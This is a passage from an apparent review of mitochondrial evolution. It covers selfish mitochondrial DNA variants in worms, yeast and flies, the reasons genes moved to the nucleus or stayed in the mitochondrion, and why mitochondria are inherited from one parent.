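The model's most important limit is that the host cannot influence which of its symbionts win. A host that takes more from its symbionts takes equally from all of them, and it can neither reward the helpful ones nor remove the selfish ones. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model therefore gives the host no reason to provide for its symbionts. Real cells can break down failing mitochondria, and they control the copying of mitochondrial DNA through genes in the nucleus. A host with such control might keep its symbionts helpful even below the threshold, so the model probably overstates how often exploitation wins in partnerships of this kind.

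The rate of horizontal transmission is also fixed. In reality, a host that kept foreign symbionts out would suffer less from selfish ones, and Lynch and colleagues expect hosts to evolve to do this. Inheriting symbionts from only one parent has a similar effect in species that reproduce sexually.

In the model, every mutation that helps one partner harms the other. Both can still gain overall, but only if each takes things that are worth more to it than to its partner. This assumed trade-off partly explains the finding that the host gains a lasting benefit only under a narrow set of conditions. If mutations that help both sides are common in real partnerships, cooperation should evolve more easily than it does in the model.

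Finally, Lynch and colleagues assume that each cell holds only one type of symbiont most of the time, since a new variant either takes over quickly or disappears. This simplification is reasonable for small numbers of symbionts, but it fits mitochondria less well because different variants of their DNA can persist side by side for many generations.

### Selfish DNA in worms

Copies of mitochondrial DNA still compete within cells, though they retain few genes. A cell or organism that carries more than one variant of this DNA is heteroplasmic. In *Friend turned foe*, Sequeira, O'Keefe and colleagues (2024) call a variant selfish if it has a transmission advantage over other copies but doesn't benefit its host, or even harms it.

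They studied a deletion that arose spontaneously in the laboratory worm *C. elegans*. It removed 1,034 letters of mitochondrial DNA, including parts of two genes for the energy chain. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, so one worm can start a line on its own.

To measure competition within worms, the team started 15 lines from the offspring of a worm in which 34% of the mitochondrial DNA had the deletion. They let only one worm per line reproduce in each generation, which largely removed competition between worms. The deletion's average share across the lines rose to 56% by the fifth generation and 77% by the tenth. If the deletion had spread only by chance, that average should have stayed about the same.

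The deletion severely harmed the worms. In lines where about 86% of the mitochondrial DNA carried it, worms had 64% fewer offspring than normal worms and were a third less likely to survive to adulthood. They took 66 hours to mature instead of 48, and lived 11 days instead of 15.

Sequeira and colleagues also set up six populations, each with 50 carriers and 50 normal worms. After seven generations, they found no carriers in four of them and few in the other two. They estimated that carriers were 41% less fit. In populations without normal worms, every worm tested still had the deletion after 60 generations, so carriers had declined in the mixed populations because normal worms outbred them, not because they had lost the deletion.

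Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020), in *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, measured both levels of selection on an older deletion, *uaDf5*. It affects four protein-coding genes, and carriers use less oxygen, have fewer offspring and develop more slowly. Across 30 families kept apart from one another, the deletion's share fell between parent and embryo, then rose as the offspring grew, and on average ended higher in adult offspring than in their parents. Its advantage shrank as it became more common, and largely disappeared at a share of 75% to 80%.

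Carriers of the deletion declined in all eight populations where they lived alongside normal worms. In populations of carriers alone, the share of mitochondrial DNA with the deletion stayed at about 60%. Gitschlag and colleagues propose that selection within worms and selection between them balance at this level. A worm with too high a share has fewer offspring, but the share rises again as each new worm grows.

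This balance differs from the stalemate between host and symbiont. The deletion persists because normal copies in the same cells still carry the genes it lacks. If copies with the deletion replaced all the normal ones, the worm would lose four genes it needs. The deletion's advantage also depends on how common it is, whereas the corresponding quantity in Lynch and colleagues' model, β, is constant.

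Food supply also affects the balance. When Gitschlag and colleagues gave worms less food, the deletion did worse inside them. Scarcity did not significantly change selection between worms unless they lacked DAF-16, a protein that helps them cope with stress. Among worms without DAF-16, carriers of the deletion declined faster when food was short. A host's ability to cope with hardship may therefore protect a selfish variant by making it less harmful to the host.

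### Small populations and frequent mixing

If selection among hosts keeps selfish DNA in check, such DNA should do better in small host populations, where that selection is weaker. Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke (2002), in *Conflicting levels of selection in the accumulation of mitochondrial defects*, tested this in baker's yeast. Yeast cells can live by fermenting sugar when their mitochondria fail, but they grow slowly. The team started with cells that carried both normal and defective mitochondrial DNA and grew them in populations of different sizes. The inability to use oxygen to release energy from food evolved only in the small populations. Mitochondrial mutations for antibiotic resistance, which served as a control, showed no trend in populations of any size, so it is unlikely that small populations favour mitochondrial mutations in general.

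Worms show the same pattern. Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015), in *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large, Experimental Populations*, kept six natural strains of *C. briggsae*, a relative of *C. elegans*, in populations of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 for up to 50 generations. Deletions spread in the small populations but not in the large ones. The earlier study *Selfish Little Circles* followed 142 lines through ten generations of severe bottlenecks. The share of mitochondrial DNA carrying one particular deletion rose detectably in 37 lines and fell detectably in none. Inherited copies probably account for most of this rise, rather than new deletions forming repeatedly at the same place, because 13 of the 17 lines sequenced at the end had exactly the original deletion.

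The model also predicts that selfish symbionts do better when they can move between host families. In yeast, mating gives mitochondrial DNA this opportunity because both parents pass on their mitochondria. *Sex drives intracellular conflict in yeast* (Harrison, MacLean and colleagues, 2014) found that defective mitochondria quickly invaded populations that reproduced sexually but not those that reproduced asexually. A defect in an asexual line stays there and disappears if the line dies out, whereas regular mating can carry it into healthy lines before that happens.

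In *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast*, Kashko, Muravyov and colleagues (2025) crossed normal yeast with 22 petite strains that had lost between 23% and 85% of their mitochondrial DNA. Depending on the strain, between 19% and 90% of the offspring were petites. Another strain, which had kept only about 2,200 letters of its mitochondrial DNA, produced 99% petites.

Part of the explanation is that petite cells carry more copies of mitochondrial DNA, so they contribute more to the offspring. Kashko and colleagues simulated crosses in which the petite parent's DNA had no advantage other than its extra copies. Most of the real strains produced more petites than the simulation predicted, which suggests that their DNA also did better inside the offspring's cells. The size of this second advantage is uncertain, because estimates for the normal strain ranged from 3 to 27 copies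 per cell depending on the method. But the advantage remained, on average, when the team varied the number of copies in the simulation.

Only some defective genomes are strong competitors. *Rapid evolution of cheating mitochondrial genomes in small yeast populations* (2013) found few cheats in a large sample of new petites. Cheats did evolve when the experimenters forced the yeast to mate with other lines, even though they repeatedly cut the populations down to limit both new mutations and selection. A supply of defective mutants was therefore not enough for cheats to evolve, and regular mixing gave the rare cheats a way to spread.

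### A takeover that kills the host

In fruit flies, competition between mitochondrial genomes can destroy the host. Ma and O'Farrell (2016), in *Selfish drive can trump function when animal mitochondrial genomes compete*, injected material from one fly embryo into another to create flies with two different mitochondrial genomes. One genome had a mutation that disables an essential enzyme of the energy chain at 29°C. The other, from a distantly related line of the same species, had a working version.

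The defective genome displaced the working one within several generations. At 29°C, the flies did well while they had a modest share of the working genome, and died as it disappeared. *A Genome-wide Screen Reveals that Reducing Mitochondrial DNA Polymerase Can Promote Elimination of Deleterious Mitochondrial Mutations* reports a repeat of the experiment in which the working genome was down to about 10% by the fourth generation. Researchers could still reverse the takeover at that point by removing one of the fly's two copies of a nuclear gene for copying mitochondrial DNA.

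The defective genome destroyed itself along with its host. Their shared fate did not prevent this, because the genome benefited from fast copying in every generation before the last. Natural selection cannot act on future harm, so tying a selfish variant's fate to its host's restrains the variant only if hosts that carry more of it leave fewer offspring early enough for other hosts to replace them. In these lines, every fly carried the defective genome, so there were no unaffected flies to replace them.

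One of the five lines that Ma and O'Farrell followed at 29°C survived. Its flies had a new genome that combined the working genes of one parent genome with the non-coding region of the other. This region contains the sites where copying starts. The combined genome worked and competed well, and it became dominant. The competitive advantage therefore came from the non-coding region, not from how well the genes worked. Ma and O'Farrell suspect that this region speeds up copying, but they did not identify the mechanism.

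They found the reverse case in a genome from another species, *Drosophila yakuba*. Laboratory-species flies with only this genome were as healthy as normal flies. Yet at 25°C, every laboratory-species genome the team paired with it in the same flies displaced it, including some that made flies much less healthy. The *yakuba* genome persisted only at 29°C, and only against the genome with the disabled enzyme. It stayed at about 4% for more than 30 generations because selection for a working enzyme offset its weakness as a competitor.

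These pairings were artificial, because inheritance from the mother normally keeps such distantly related genomes out of the same fly. The experiments therefore show what can happen when such genomes are together, but not how often this happens in nature. Ma and O'Farrell had earlier paired the same defective genome with a closely related one, and the defective genome's share fell at 29°C, as expected if the better-working genome wins.

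Biologists have found few selfish mitochondrial variants in wild animals, but they may be missing some. The review *A battle for transmission* points out that selfish spread is noticeable only when the variant also harms its host, and that a variant that does too much harm can die out with its hosts. Biologists would then mostly find variants that harm their hosts enough to be noticed but not enough to kill them off.

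The mix of mitochondrial DNA variants can also change through selection among cells, without competition within them. *Single-cell analysis reveals context-dependent, cell-level selection of mtDNA* found that, in dividing cells grown in culture, the share of a variant stayed stable within individual cell lines. Harmful variants became rarer overall because the cells that carried many of them grew more slowly. This was enough to explain the decline, so some harmful variants have no advantage inside the cell.

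## How genes moved to the nucleus, and why some stayed

The mitochondrial variants that compete inside worms, yeast and flies carry only a small remnant of the original bacterium's genome. Mitochondria have fewer than 5% of the genes found in their free-living relatives, according to *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer* (Kelly, 2021). They have between 1 and about 70 protein-coding genes, depending on the species, according to *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues, 2024).

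Mitochondria lost most of their genes early. The bacterium they came from had more than 1,000. Every known mitochondrial genome contains some subset of the same 69 protein-coding genes, so the mitochondria of the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes probably had about that many. Since then, long periods with little change have alternated with bursts of loss. The line leading to most animals was down to 13 protein-coding genes hundreds of millions of years ago and has barely changed since, while many flowering plants are still losing genes from their mitochondria.

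### Deletion, transfer and replacement

Sloan, Warren and colleagues (2018), in *Cytonuclear integration and coevolution*, distinguish three ways a mitochondrion can lose a gene. In deletion, the gene disappears and nothing takes its place, usually because life inside a host has made it unnecessary. In transfer, which biologists call endosymbiotic gene transfer, a copy of the gene reaches the nucleus and takes over the original's function. In replacement, a different gene that was already in the nucleus takes over that function.

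Transfer RNAs, the small molecules that bring amino acids to the ribosome, are a clear case of replacement. Sloan and colleagues know of no working transfer RNA gene that has moved from an organelle to the nucleus. When mitochondria lose these genes, they generally import the host's transfer RNAs. Replacement also explains the loss of the bacterial equipment for finishing cytochrome c, a protein that carries electrons in the energy chain. Butenko and colleagues count at least 17 times that a lineage lost this equipment, which needs four mitochondrial genes, and used a single nuclear gene instead. The host had no substitutes for most of the energy chain's proteins, so the genes for those proteins that left the mitochondrion mostly moved to the nucleus.

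Transfer and replacement are easy to confuse because both result in a nuclear gene that serves the mitochondrion. Many of the nuclear genes that make proteins for human mitochondria never belonged to the bacterium, and many genes that did come from it now make proteins that work elsewhere in the cell.

All three routes can make the bacterium dependent on its host, but only transfer keeps the bacterium's own gene in use, as part of the host's genome.

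### How a gene moves

A transfer begins when DNA escapes from a mitochondrion. Cells regularly break down faulty mitochondria, and this can release their DNA. *Molecular Poltergeists* (Hazkani-Covo, Zeller and Martin, 2010) describes yeast mutants that break down abnormal mitochondria more often than usual and also leak more mitochondrial DNA into the nucleus. The single-celled red alga *Cyanidioschyzon* has no detectable mitochondrial DNA in its nucleus, probably because it has only one mitochondrion and cannot survive without it.

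The escaped DNA must then join a chromosome. When a chromosome breaks, the cell's repair machinery reconnects the broken ends and sometimes inserts a stray piece of DNA between them. Most of these insertions do nothing and eventually disappear.

To work in the nucleus, the gene needs a new promoter, the stretch of DNA where the cell starts copying a gene into RNA, because mitochondrial promoters do not work there. To return to the mitochondrion, the protein usually also needs an address signal, a short sequence that marks it for import. According to *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome*, a gene may occasionally land where it has what it needs, but most successful transfers probably depended on later rearrangements that placed the gene beside a nuclear promoter. These rearrangements have to happen fairly soon, because plants rapidly lose newly inserted chloroplast DNA from the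 nucleus.

Butenko and colleagues found that many ribosomal proteins of single-celled eukaryotes reach the mitochondrion without a recognisable signal at the usual end. A few that mitochondria still make already contain a possible signal, which could make it easier for their genes to move to the nucleus.

Helper molecules then guide the new protein to the mitochondrion, where it passes through a channel in the outer membrane, called TOM, and often through a second one in the inner membrane, called TIM23. An enzyme cuts off the address signal, and the protein folds into its working shape. This import process allows a gene to leave the mitochondrion while its protein continues to work there. Some of the host's other proteins also enter by accident. Sloan and colleagues suggest that these proteins sometimes duplicated the work of a mitochondrial gene, which the mitochondrion could then lose.

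The nuclear and mitochondrial copies both work for a time, sometimes for tens of millions of years. Some legumes still have two copies of *cox2*, a gene for part of the energy chain, and either copy can disappear. In some plant groups, the nuclear copy seems to have disappeared after it had begun to work (Szafranski 2017, *Intercompartmental Piecewise Gene Transfer*).

The transfer is complete when the mitochondrion loses its copy of the gene. Until then, losing the nuclear copy restores the original arrangement, but afterwards the gene is unlikely to return, because nuclear DNA would have to enter a mitochondrion and work there. Kelly points out that a cell can survive the destruction of one mitochondrion but not of its nucleus, so DNA has far fewer chances to move from the nucleus to a mitochondrion than the other way. Nuclear genes also tend to acquire introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt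 the gene and must be cut out of its RNA copy, and mitochondria lack the nucleus's machinery for cutting them out.

DNA can also move from the nucleus into the mitochondrial genome, but Butenko and colleagues cite corals and plants as the only demonstrated cases. The coral case is uncertain because the gene involved, which probably repairs DNA, may have come from a virus or another bacterium instead.

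### How often DNA reaches the nucleus

Hazkani-Covo and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which Thorsness and Fox measured how often DNA moves from the mitochondria to the nucleus in baker's yeast. Their yeast could not make uracil, a building block of RNA, because the nuclear gene for it was defective. The researchers put a working copy on a separate piece of DNA inside the mitochondria and grew the cells without uracil. Only cells in which this DNA had reached the nucleus could grow. This happened in about one in 50,000 cells per generation (2 × 10⁻⁵).

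The experiment measured only escape, because the gene already had a nuclear promoter and did not have to join a chromosome to work. The true rate is probably higher, since the test could not detect fragments that lacked the complete gene.

Two laboratories measured the rate of the next step using tobacco chloroplasts. Each put an antibiotic resistance gene into the chloroplast's DNA, designed to work only if it moved to the nucleus. According to *Nuclear Integrants of Organellar DNA Contribute to Genome Structure and Evolution*, one group found a new insertion in about one of every 16,000 pollen grains, and the other in about one of every 5 million body cells. These rates differ about 300-fold, so even one species has no single rate. Both are underestimates, again because the researchers could detect only fragments that carried the resistance gene.

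Mitochondrial DNA is still entering the human nuclear genome. The standard reference sequence contains 766 insertions, according to *Liberties of the genome*. In *Nuclear-embedded mitochondrial DNA sequences in 66,083 human genomes*, Wei, Schon and colleagues (2022) found 1,637 different insertions that are not in the reference among the 53,574 people in their main sample. Nearly everyone had at least one of these, and the average was 4.7 per person.

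Wei and colleagues looked for new insertions by comparing 8,201 children with both parents. They found three insertions that neither parent had, in children from two families. Counting each family once, this is about one in 4,100 births, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between one in 1,100 and one in 34,000.

Body cells also gain insertions of mitochondrial DNA. *Frequent somatic transfer of mitochondrial DNA into the nuclear genome* reports 12 insertions in 587 human cancers. If about 1,000 cell generations separate a tumour from the fertilised egg, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ insertions per cell generation. This matches the yeast figure largely by coincidence, because the yeast experiment counted escapes of DNA from the mitochondria, while the cancer study counted completed insertions.

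About 130 million children are born each year, so the central estimate of Wei and colleagues implies that some 30,000 of them are born with a new insertion. Almost none of these insertions could become a working gene. Half of those in the study were no longer than 156 letters, too short to hold even the smallest protein-coding gene in human mitochondria. The insertions that the team examined more closely carried chemical marks that silence DNA. Larger insertions were also rarer in the population, which suggests that natural selection removes them.

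Szafranski reports fairly recent transfers of working genes in plants and single-celled eukaryotes, but none in animals or fungi. Enough mitochondrial DNA reaches the nucleus in animals, so something must prevent it from taking over the function of a mitochondrial gene.

### Why the nucleus ended up with the genes

The simplest explanation is the "gene-transfer ratchet", which W. Ford Doolittle proposed in 1998. Mitochondrial DNA keeps arriving in the nucleus, and very occasionally a piece begins to work there. If the mitochondrion then happens to lose its own copy, the change is practically irreversible. Over enough time, genes would accumulate in the nucleus even if neither location were better.

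Sloan and colleagues treat this as the default explanation, which other accounts must improve on. It explains the direction of movement well. But on its own it predicts that genes should keep leaving until none remain, and it doesn't explain why animals still have 13.

#### Protection from mutation

A second explanation is that genes are safer in the nucleus, away from the DNA-damaging molecules that respiration produces. Mitochondria also rarely recombine their DNA with that of other lineages, so harmful mutations may accumulate because they can't easily be separated from good genes. Biologists call this accumulation Muller's ratchet.

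The evidence does not fit well with the idea that genes moved to the nucleus because they accumulate fewer harmful mutations there. Mitochondrial genes mutate much faster than nuclear genes in most animals, but often not in other organisms. In land plants they usually mutate more slowly, yet flowering plants are among the few groups still moving genes to the nucleus. Chloroplasts seem largely to escape Muller's ratchet, probably because they can use one copy of their DNA to repair another, but they too have lost most of their genes.

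Butenko and colleagues also argue, on theoretical grounds, that the nucleus's lower mutation rate cannot lead selection to favour a transfer. The lower rate protects a gene in future generations, but it does not make the cell that carries the gene any fitter today. Mutation can still promote transfer by destroying the mitochondrion's copy when the nucleus already has a working one.

#### The cost of extra copies

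Kelly proposed a benefit that a cell would receive immediately. A human cell has two copies of each nuclear gene but about 5,000 copies of its mitochondrial DNA. Moving a gene to the nucleus saves the cost of making thousands of copies of it. The cell then has to pay for importing the protein, so the net saving is:

ATP saved = A × (M − N) − L × I × P

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | ATP needed to make one copy of the gene |
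| M | Copies of mitochondrial DNA per cell |
| N | Copies of the nuclear genome per cell |
| L | Length of the protein in amino acids |
| I | ATP needed to import one amino acid |
| P | Number of copies of the protein that the cell must import |

Making one pair of DNA letters takes about 40 ATP, so a gene of 1,000 letters takes about 40,000. When the gene moves to the nucleus, a human cell has 4,998 fewer copies of it to make, which saves 40,000 × 4,998, or about 200 million ATP. The gene's protein would be about 333 amino acids long. If import takes 2 ATP per amino acid, importing each copy of the protein takes about 670 ATP, so the move saves energy overall as long as the cell needs fewer than about 300,000 copies of the protein.

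Estimates of the import cost range from 0.05 to 5 ATP per amino acid. The number of protein copies at which the move stops paying depends heavily on this figure and on how many mitochondrial genomes the cell has:

| Cell | Mitochondrial genomes | Limit at 0.05 ATP | Limit at 2 ATP | Limit at 5 ATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5,000 | 12 million | 300,000 | 120,000 |
| Baker's yeast | 200 | 475,000 | 12,000 | 4,800 |
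| Thale cress (a small plant) | 100 | 235,000 | 5,900 | 2,400 |

A human cell has roughly a billion protein molecules, and about 5% of them are in its mitochondria. These are of some 1,100 kinds, with an average of about 45,000 copies of each, which is well below the limit even at the highest energy use for import. Cells that replace their proteins several times between divisions would have to import more. Kelly found that moving most genes still saved energy even with 50 replacements per division, as long as the cell had many mitochondrial genomes.

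The calculation also predicts that genes for proteins the cell needs in very large numbers should stay. Kelly tested this using protein counts from a living alphaproteobacterium as a stand-in for the mitochondrion's ancestor. On average, the proteins encoded by the genes that mitochondria had kept were more abundant in the bacterium. This held for yeast, for thale cress and across all the complete mitochondrial genomes in a public database. The difference was not significant for humans, but a real one would be hard to detect with only 13 genes.

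Natural selection can act on the saving only if it matters to the cell as a whole. Kelly estimates that moving a typical gene to the nucleus would save around 0.001% of the cell's energy budget if the cell has about 100 organelle genomes, and around 0.01% if it has 1,000. If saved energy translates directly into offspring, a 0.001% advantage can spread reliably only in populations well above 100,000, a size that many microbial populations reach.

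The saving cannot explain the first transfers, however. Kelly assumes that the bacterium probably started with one genome per host cell, and one bacterial copy of a gene takes no more resources to maintain than the host's one or two. Moving a gene would therefore have saved resources only after bacterial genomes had multiplied inside the cell. The saving also comes only at the end of a transfer, because the cell has to maintain both copies until one is lost. It helps to explain why the mitochondrion's copy so often disappears, but not how the nuclear copy came to work.

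#### Control by the host

A fourth explanation is that the host gained by controlling the organelle's genes. The host has this control now, and nuclear genes even run the copying of mitochondrial DNA. But Kelly notes that bacteria regulate their genes as effectively as eukaryotes do, so it is unclear what the host would have gained by moving the organelle's genes to the nucleus. Butenko and colleagues also see no obvious way better regulation could have brought an immediate benefit. Each transfer had to succeed regardless of the control that hundreds of transfers would eventually create. The host's control may therefore be a consequence of gene transfer rather than the reason for it.

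#### Bursts in small populations

Butenko and colleagues compared 86 species to see when genes had moved. Transfers were rare and clustered. Most lineages kept almost the same genes for very long periods, and then some lost many at once. The ancestors of the malaria parasite and its relatives, for example, lost every gene for mitochondrial ribosomal proteins. Some genes also moved more often than others. The gene *atp1* moved to the nucleus at least 16 times in different lineages, while *rps1* apparently never did.

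The "burst-upon-drift" model assumes that a newly transferred gene usually works slightly worse than the original. In a large population, selection preserves the mitochondrial copy and the nuclear one eventually disappears. In a small population, selection is weaker. If mitochondrial DNA is also mutating quickly, mutations may destroy the mitochondrial copy, and cells with only the inferior nuclear copy may take over by chance. Many genes can move in such a period. Selection improves the nuclear copies when the population recovers, after the mitochondrial ones have been lost.

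This model and Kelly's seem to conflict, since a small energy saving matters most in large populations. Which is right depends on how well a gene works just after it moves. If the new copy works as well as the old one, even a 0.001% saving can decide the outcome. If the new copy reduces the cell's reproduction by 1%, that loss is a thousand times larger than the saving. Every successful laboratory transfer of a yeast mitochondrial gene that Butenko and colleagues discuss left the cells with some defect, which favours their model. However, far more transfers have occurred in nature than in any laboratory, and some may occasionally have produced a copy that caused no defect.

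The model's main weakness is that nobody has independent evidence of the ancient population crashes it requires. Butenko and colleagues infer the crashes from the same bursts of gene transfer that the crashes are meant to explain. They also acknowledge that some bursts may be illusory, appearing only because species with intermediate numbers of genes died out or remain undiscovered.

The ratchet remains the best general explanation for why genes moved to the nucleus rather than out of it, because it relies on a flow of DNA that researchers have measured. Chance in small populations and the energy saving probably affected when particular genes moved. None of these explanations requires the bacterium's descendants to have gained anything.

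### Why some genes stayed

One possible barrier to gene transfer is the genetic code, the rules by which cells translate groups of three DNA letters into amino acids. Mitochondria in many species use slightly different rules from the nucleus. In animal mitochondria, for example, TGA stands for the amino acid tryptophan, but in the nucleus it marks the end of the protein. A transferred gene containing TGA would therefore usually produce a shortened protein.

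This may help explain why gene transfer stopped in animals. It can't be the general explanation, because many mitochondria that use the standard code have kept more genes than ours. Some plant mitochondria edit their RNA before making a protein from it, which creates a similar problem, but flowering plants have moved such genes anyway. In some cases, the mitochondrion seems to have first turned edited RNA back into DNA, producing a version of the gene that the nucleus could use.

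#### Proteins that repel water

Many of the remaining genes encode proteins that sit in the mitochondrion's inner membrane. These proteins are hydrophobic, meaning they repel water. When a ribosome outside the mitochondrion makes one, the cell may wrongly send it to the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes that handles many other membrane proteins. Even if the protein reaches the mitochondrion, it may get stuck on the way in.

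Researchers tested this by having cultured cells make each of the 13 human mitochondrial proteins outside their mitochondria. According to Szafranski, 12 ended up in the endoplasmic reticulum, even with an attached signal that directs proteins to the mitochondria. Only ATP8, the shortest and one of the least hydrophobic, reached the mitochondria.

Researchers used the legumes with two copies of *cox2* for a more precise test. The protein from the nuclear copy could enter isolated mitochondria, but the protein from the mitochondrial copy could not, even with the same address signal. The main difference was in the first segment that crosses the membrane. When researchers replaced two hydrophobic amino acids there with the ones found in the nuclear version, the mitochondrial version could enter too. The reverse change reduced import of the nuclear version. This is strong evidence that hydrophobicity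 blocked import, at least for this protein.

Genes that moved in pieces fit the same explanation. In some green algae, *cox2* has split in two. The part encoding the protein's hydrophilic end is in the nucleus, and the part encoding its hydrophobic, membrane-crossing end is still in the mitochondrion. In many single-celled eukaryotes, only the part of *cox1* that encodes a short hydrophilic end of the protein has moved. Szafranski knows of no case in which the part encoding the hydrophobic portion of either protein moved and the other part stayed.

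Researchers have had mixed results moving other genes to the nucleus in the laboratory. Butenko and colleagues list six human mitochondrial genes that failed to work from the nucleus, while nuclear copies of *atp6* and *atp8* sometimes compensated for defective mitochondrial ones. In yeast, researchers have moved *atp8* and *rps3*. They have also moved *cox2* and *atp9*, after making the proteins these genes encode less hydrophobic.

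Hydrophobicity is not the only obstacle. *Transfer of chloroplast rbcL and atpB genes to nucleus enables partial rescue* reports that two chloroplast genes transferred to the nucleus of the green alga *Chlamydomonas* only partly restored its ability to grow by photosynthesis, even though neither makes a protein that is embedded in a membrane. Many mitochondria also keep genes for ribosomal proteins, several of which are water-friendly. One of these genes, *rps10*, makes a protein that can enter the mitochondrion without an added address signal, yet the gene moved to the nucleus only late in the evolution of flowering plants and remained in the mitochondrion in other plants.

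#### Local control of respiration

John Allen proposed that mitochondria keep certain genes because they need to control them locally, an idea called the CoRR hypothesis ("co-location for redox regulation"). Redox refers to the transfer of electrons between molecules. If electrons back up in one mitochondrion's energy chain, they can produce harmful reactive molecules. A mitochondrion with its own genes could immediately make more of the part its chain lacks. A nucleus serving hundreds of mitochondria would have difficulty sending that part only to the one that needed it.

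The hypothesis fits the broad pattern. Mitochondria most often keep the genes for the core of the energy chain, and no known lineage that respires with oxygen has lost its mitochondrial DNA entirely. A 2019 report that the marine parasite *Amoebophrya* had done so was probably mistaken.

Direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Biologists have identified a sensor in chloroplasts that links electron flow to gene activity, but have found no comparable system shared by mitochondria in general. Defenders can reply that different lineages evolved different systems. Butenko and colleagues accept that this fits the evidence, but point out that it makes the hypothesis almost impossible to refute without finding a respiring eukaryote that has no mitochondrial DNA. CoRR also doesn't explain why many mitochondria keep genes for ribosomal proteins. A mitochondrion needs ribosomes to make any of its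 own proteins, but animal mitochondria import all the proteins in their ribosomes.

#### What comparisons between species show

Researchers have also tested these explanations statistically, by asking which features of a gene predict whether mitochondria keep it. Sloan and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Iain Johnston and Ben Williams found three: how hydrophobic the gene's protein is, how central that protein is to energy production, and what share of the gene's DNA consists of the letters G and C. Giannakis, Johnston and colleagues made a larger comparison in 2022, discussed by Butenko and colleagues, which again pointed to hydrophobicity and a central position in a protein complex. They found that differences in genetic code could matter only in particular lineages.

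These results fit both the hydrophobicity explanation and CoRR, because proteins at the core of the energy chain tend to be hydrophobic and are also the ones a mitochondrion would most need to control. Many are also abundant, so Kelly's energy calculation predicts much the same pattern. The legume experiment is more informative because it changed hydrophobicity and left the rest of the protein almost the same.

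None of these features explains why one species keeps 13 genes and another more than 60. In 2023, García Pascual, Nordbotten and Johnston proposed a model in which organisms in more variable environments benefit more from local control. It predicts that photosynthetic organisms, which experience a daily cycle of light and dark, should keep more organelle genes. Butenko and colleagues point to clear exceptions. Some green algae and other photosynthetic groups have very few mitochondrial genes, while *Blastocystis*, a gut parasite that lives without oxygen, has more than animals do. The number of genes a lineage keeps may therefore depend as much on its past bursts of gene transfer as on its present needs.

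### Cells that lost mitochondrial DNA or the whole organelle

Some eukaryotes have no mitochondrial DNA. Most of them live without oxygen and have lost the energy chain, so they no longer need the genes that other mitochondria keep. They usually retain a shrunken organelle, probably because it still assembles iron–sulphur clusters. Nuclear genes supply everything needed to build it. But the single-celled *Nyctotherus ovalis*, whose mitochondria work without oxygen and produce hydrogen, still has a mitochondrial genome and part of the energy chain.

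Baker's yeast can lose its mitochondrial DNA in a single step. According to *The Power of Yeast in Modelling Human Nuclear Mutations*, about 1% to 10% of cells, depending on the strain, spontaneously become petites, and some petites have no mitochondrial DNA. Petites cannot respire, but they can live by fermentation, so whether yeast needs this DNA depends on the food available.

The oxymonad *Monocercomonoides* could probably lose the whole mitochondrion because its ancestors had acquired genes from other bacteria that let them make iron–sulphur clusters outside it. It also did not need respiration.

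The union between host and mitochondrion has lasted in most lineages, although gene transfer prevents only the mitochondrion from leaving. The mitochondrion lacks nearly all the genes it would need to live alone. The host can still discard it if the host has another source for whatever it still provides. Transfer may even make this easier, since the host keeps any transferred genes that are useful elsewhere in the cell.

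A bacterial gene that has moved to the nucleus can still be lost. Eukaryotes that have lost their mitochondrial DNA but kept the organelle still have nuclear genes that came from the mitochondrion. The oxymonads, which have lost the organelle too, apparently have no such genes.

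## Inheritance from one parent

The mitochondrion cannot leave its host, but its DNA could still move between host families whenever an egg and a sperm fuse. In most species, offspring inherit this DNA from only one parent (uniparental inheritance), which largely prevents such movement.

Inheritance from one parent is a stricter condition than vertical transmission, which can run through both parents. Camus and colleagues cite *Rickettsia* in planthoppers and *Sodalis* in tsetse flies as examples of transmission through both. When both parents pass on bacteria, bacteria from two host families can meet and compete in the same offspring, which uniparental inheritance prevents.

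Mitochondria do not always come from the mother. Bananas inherit mitochondria from the pollen parent and chloroplasts from the seed parent, while loblolly pines do the opposite. The size difference between eggs and sperm does not fully explain inheritance from one parent, because many algae and fungi produce gametes (sex cells) of equal size and still inherit mitochondria from only one parent. These species have mating types instead of sexes. Gametes of different mating types look alike, but each can fuse only with a gamete of another type.

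### How mixing spreads a selfish variant

Suppose a selfish variant of mitochondrial DNA always replaces the normal kind when the two share a cell, and 20% of the offspring that carry it die before they can breed. At first, 1% of males and 1% of females carry it.

If both parents pass on mitochondria, an offspring carries the variant whenever either parent does. Nearly 2% of offspring therefore start life with it, and after the deaths about 1.6% of the next generation's parents carry it. If only mothers pass on mitochondria, 1% of offspring start with it and about 0.8% of the next parents carry it. Repeating the calculation gives these shares:

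| Generation | Inherited from both parents | Inherited from mothers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 78% | 0.1% |

While the variant is rare, inheritance from both parents nearly doubles the number of offspring that inherit it, so it can spread unless it kills at least half of them. Inheritance from mothers alone confines it to the families in which it arose. It can still take over within those families, as the deletions in worms did, but they then have to compete with healthier ones.

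Real selfish variants usually need several generations to take over a cell line, and some never do so completely. But the idea that mating helps them spread is well supported, since defective mitochondria invaded yeast populations that mated but not those that reproduced asexually.

### Three possible benefits

For more than thirty years, the leading explanation for uniparental inheritance was that it prevents this kind of conflict. A second explanation is that it exposes harmful mutations to natural selection, even those with no advantage inside the cell.

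In *Sexual conflict explains the extraordinary diversity of mechanisms regulating mitochondrial inheritance*, Radzvilavicius, Lane and Pomiankowski (2017) set a cell's fitness at 1 − (m/M)^ξ, where M is its number of mitochondria, m is how many of them are defective, and ξ determines how the harm builds up. If ξ is above 1, the first few defects do little damage and later ones do more, which fits what doctors see in mitochondrial disease.

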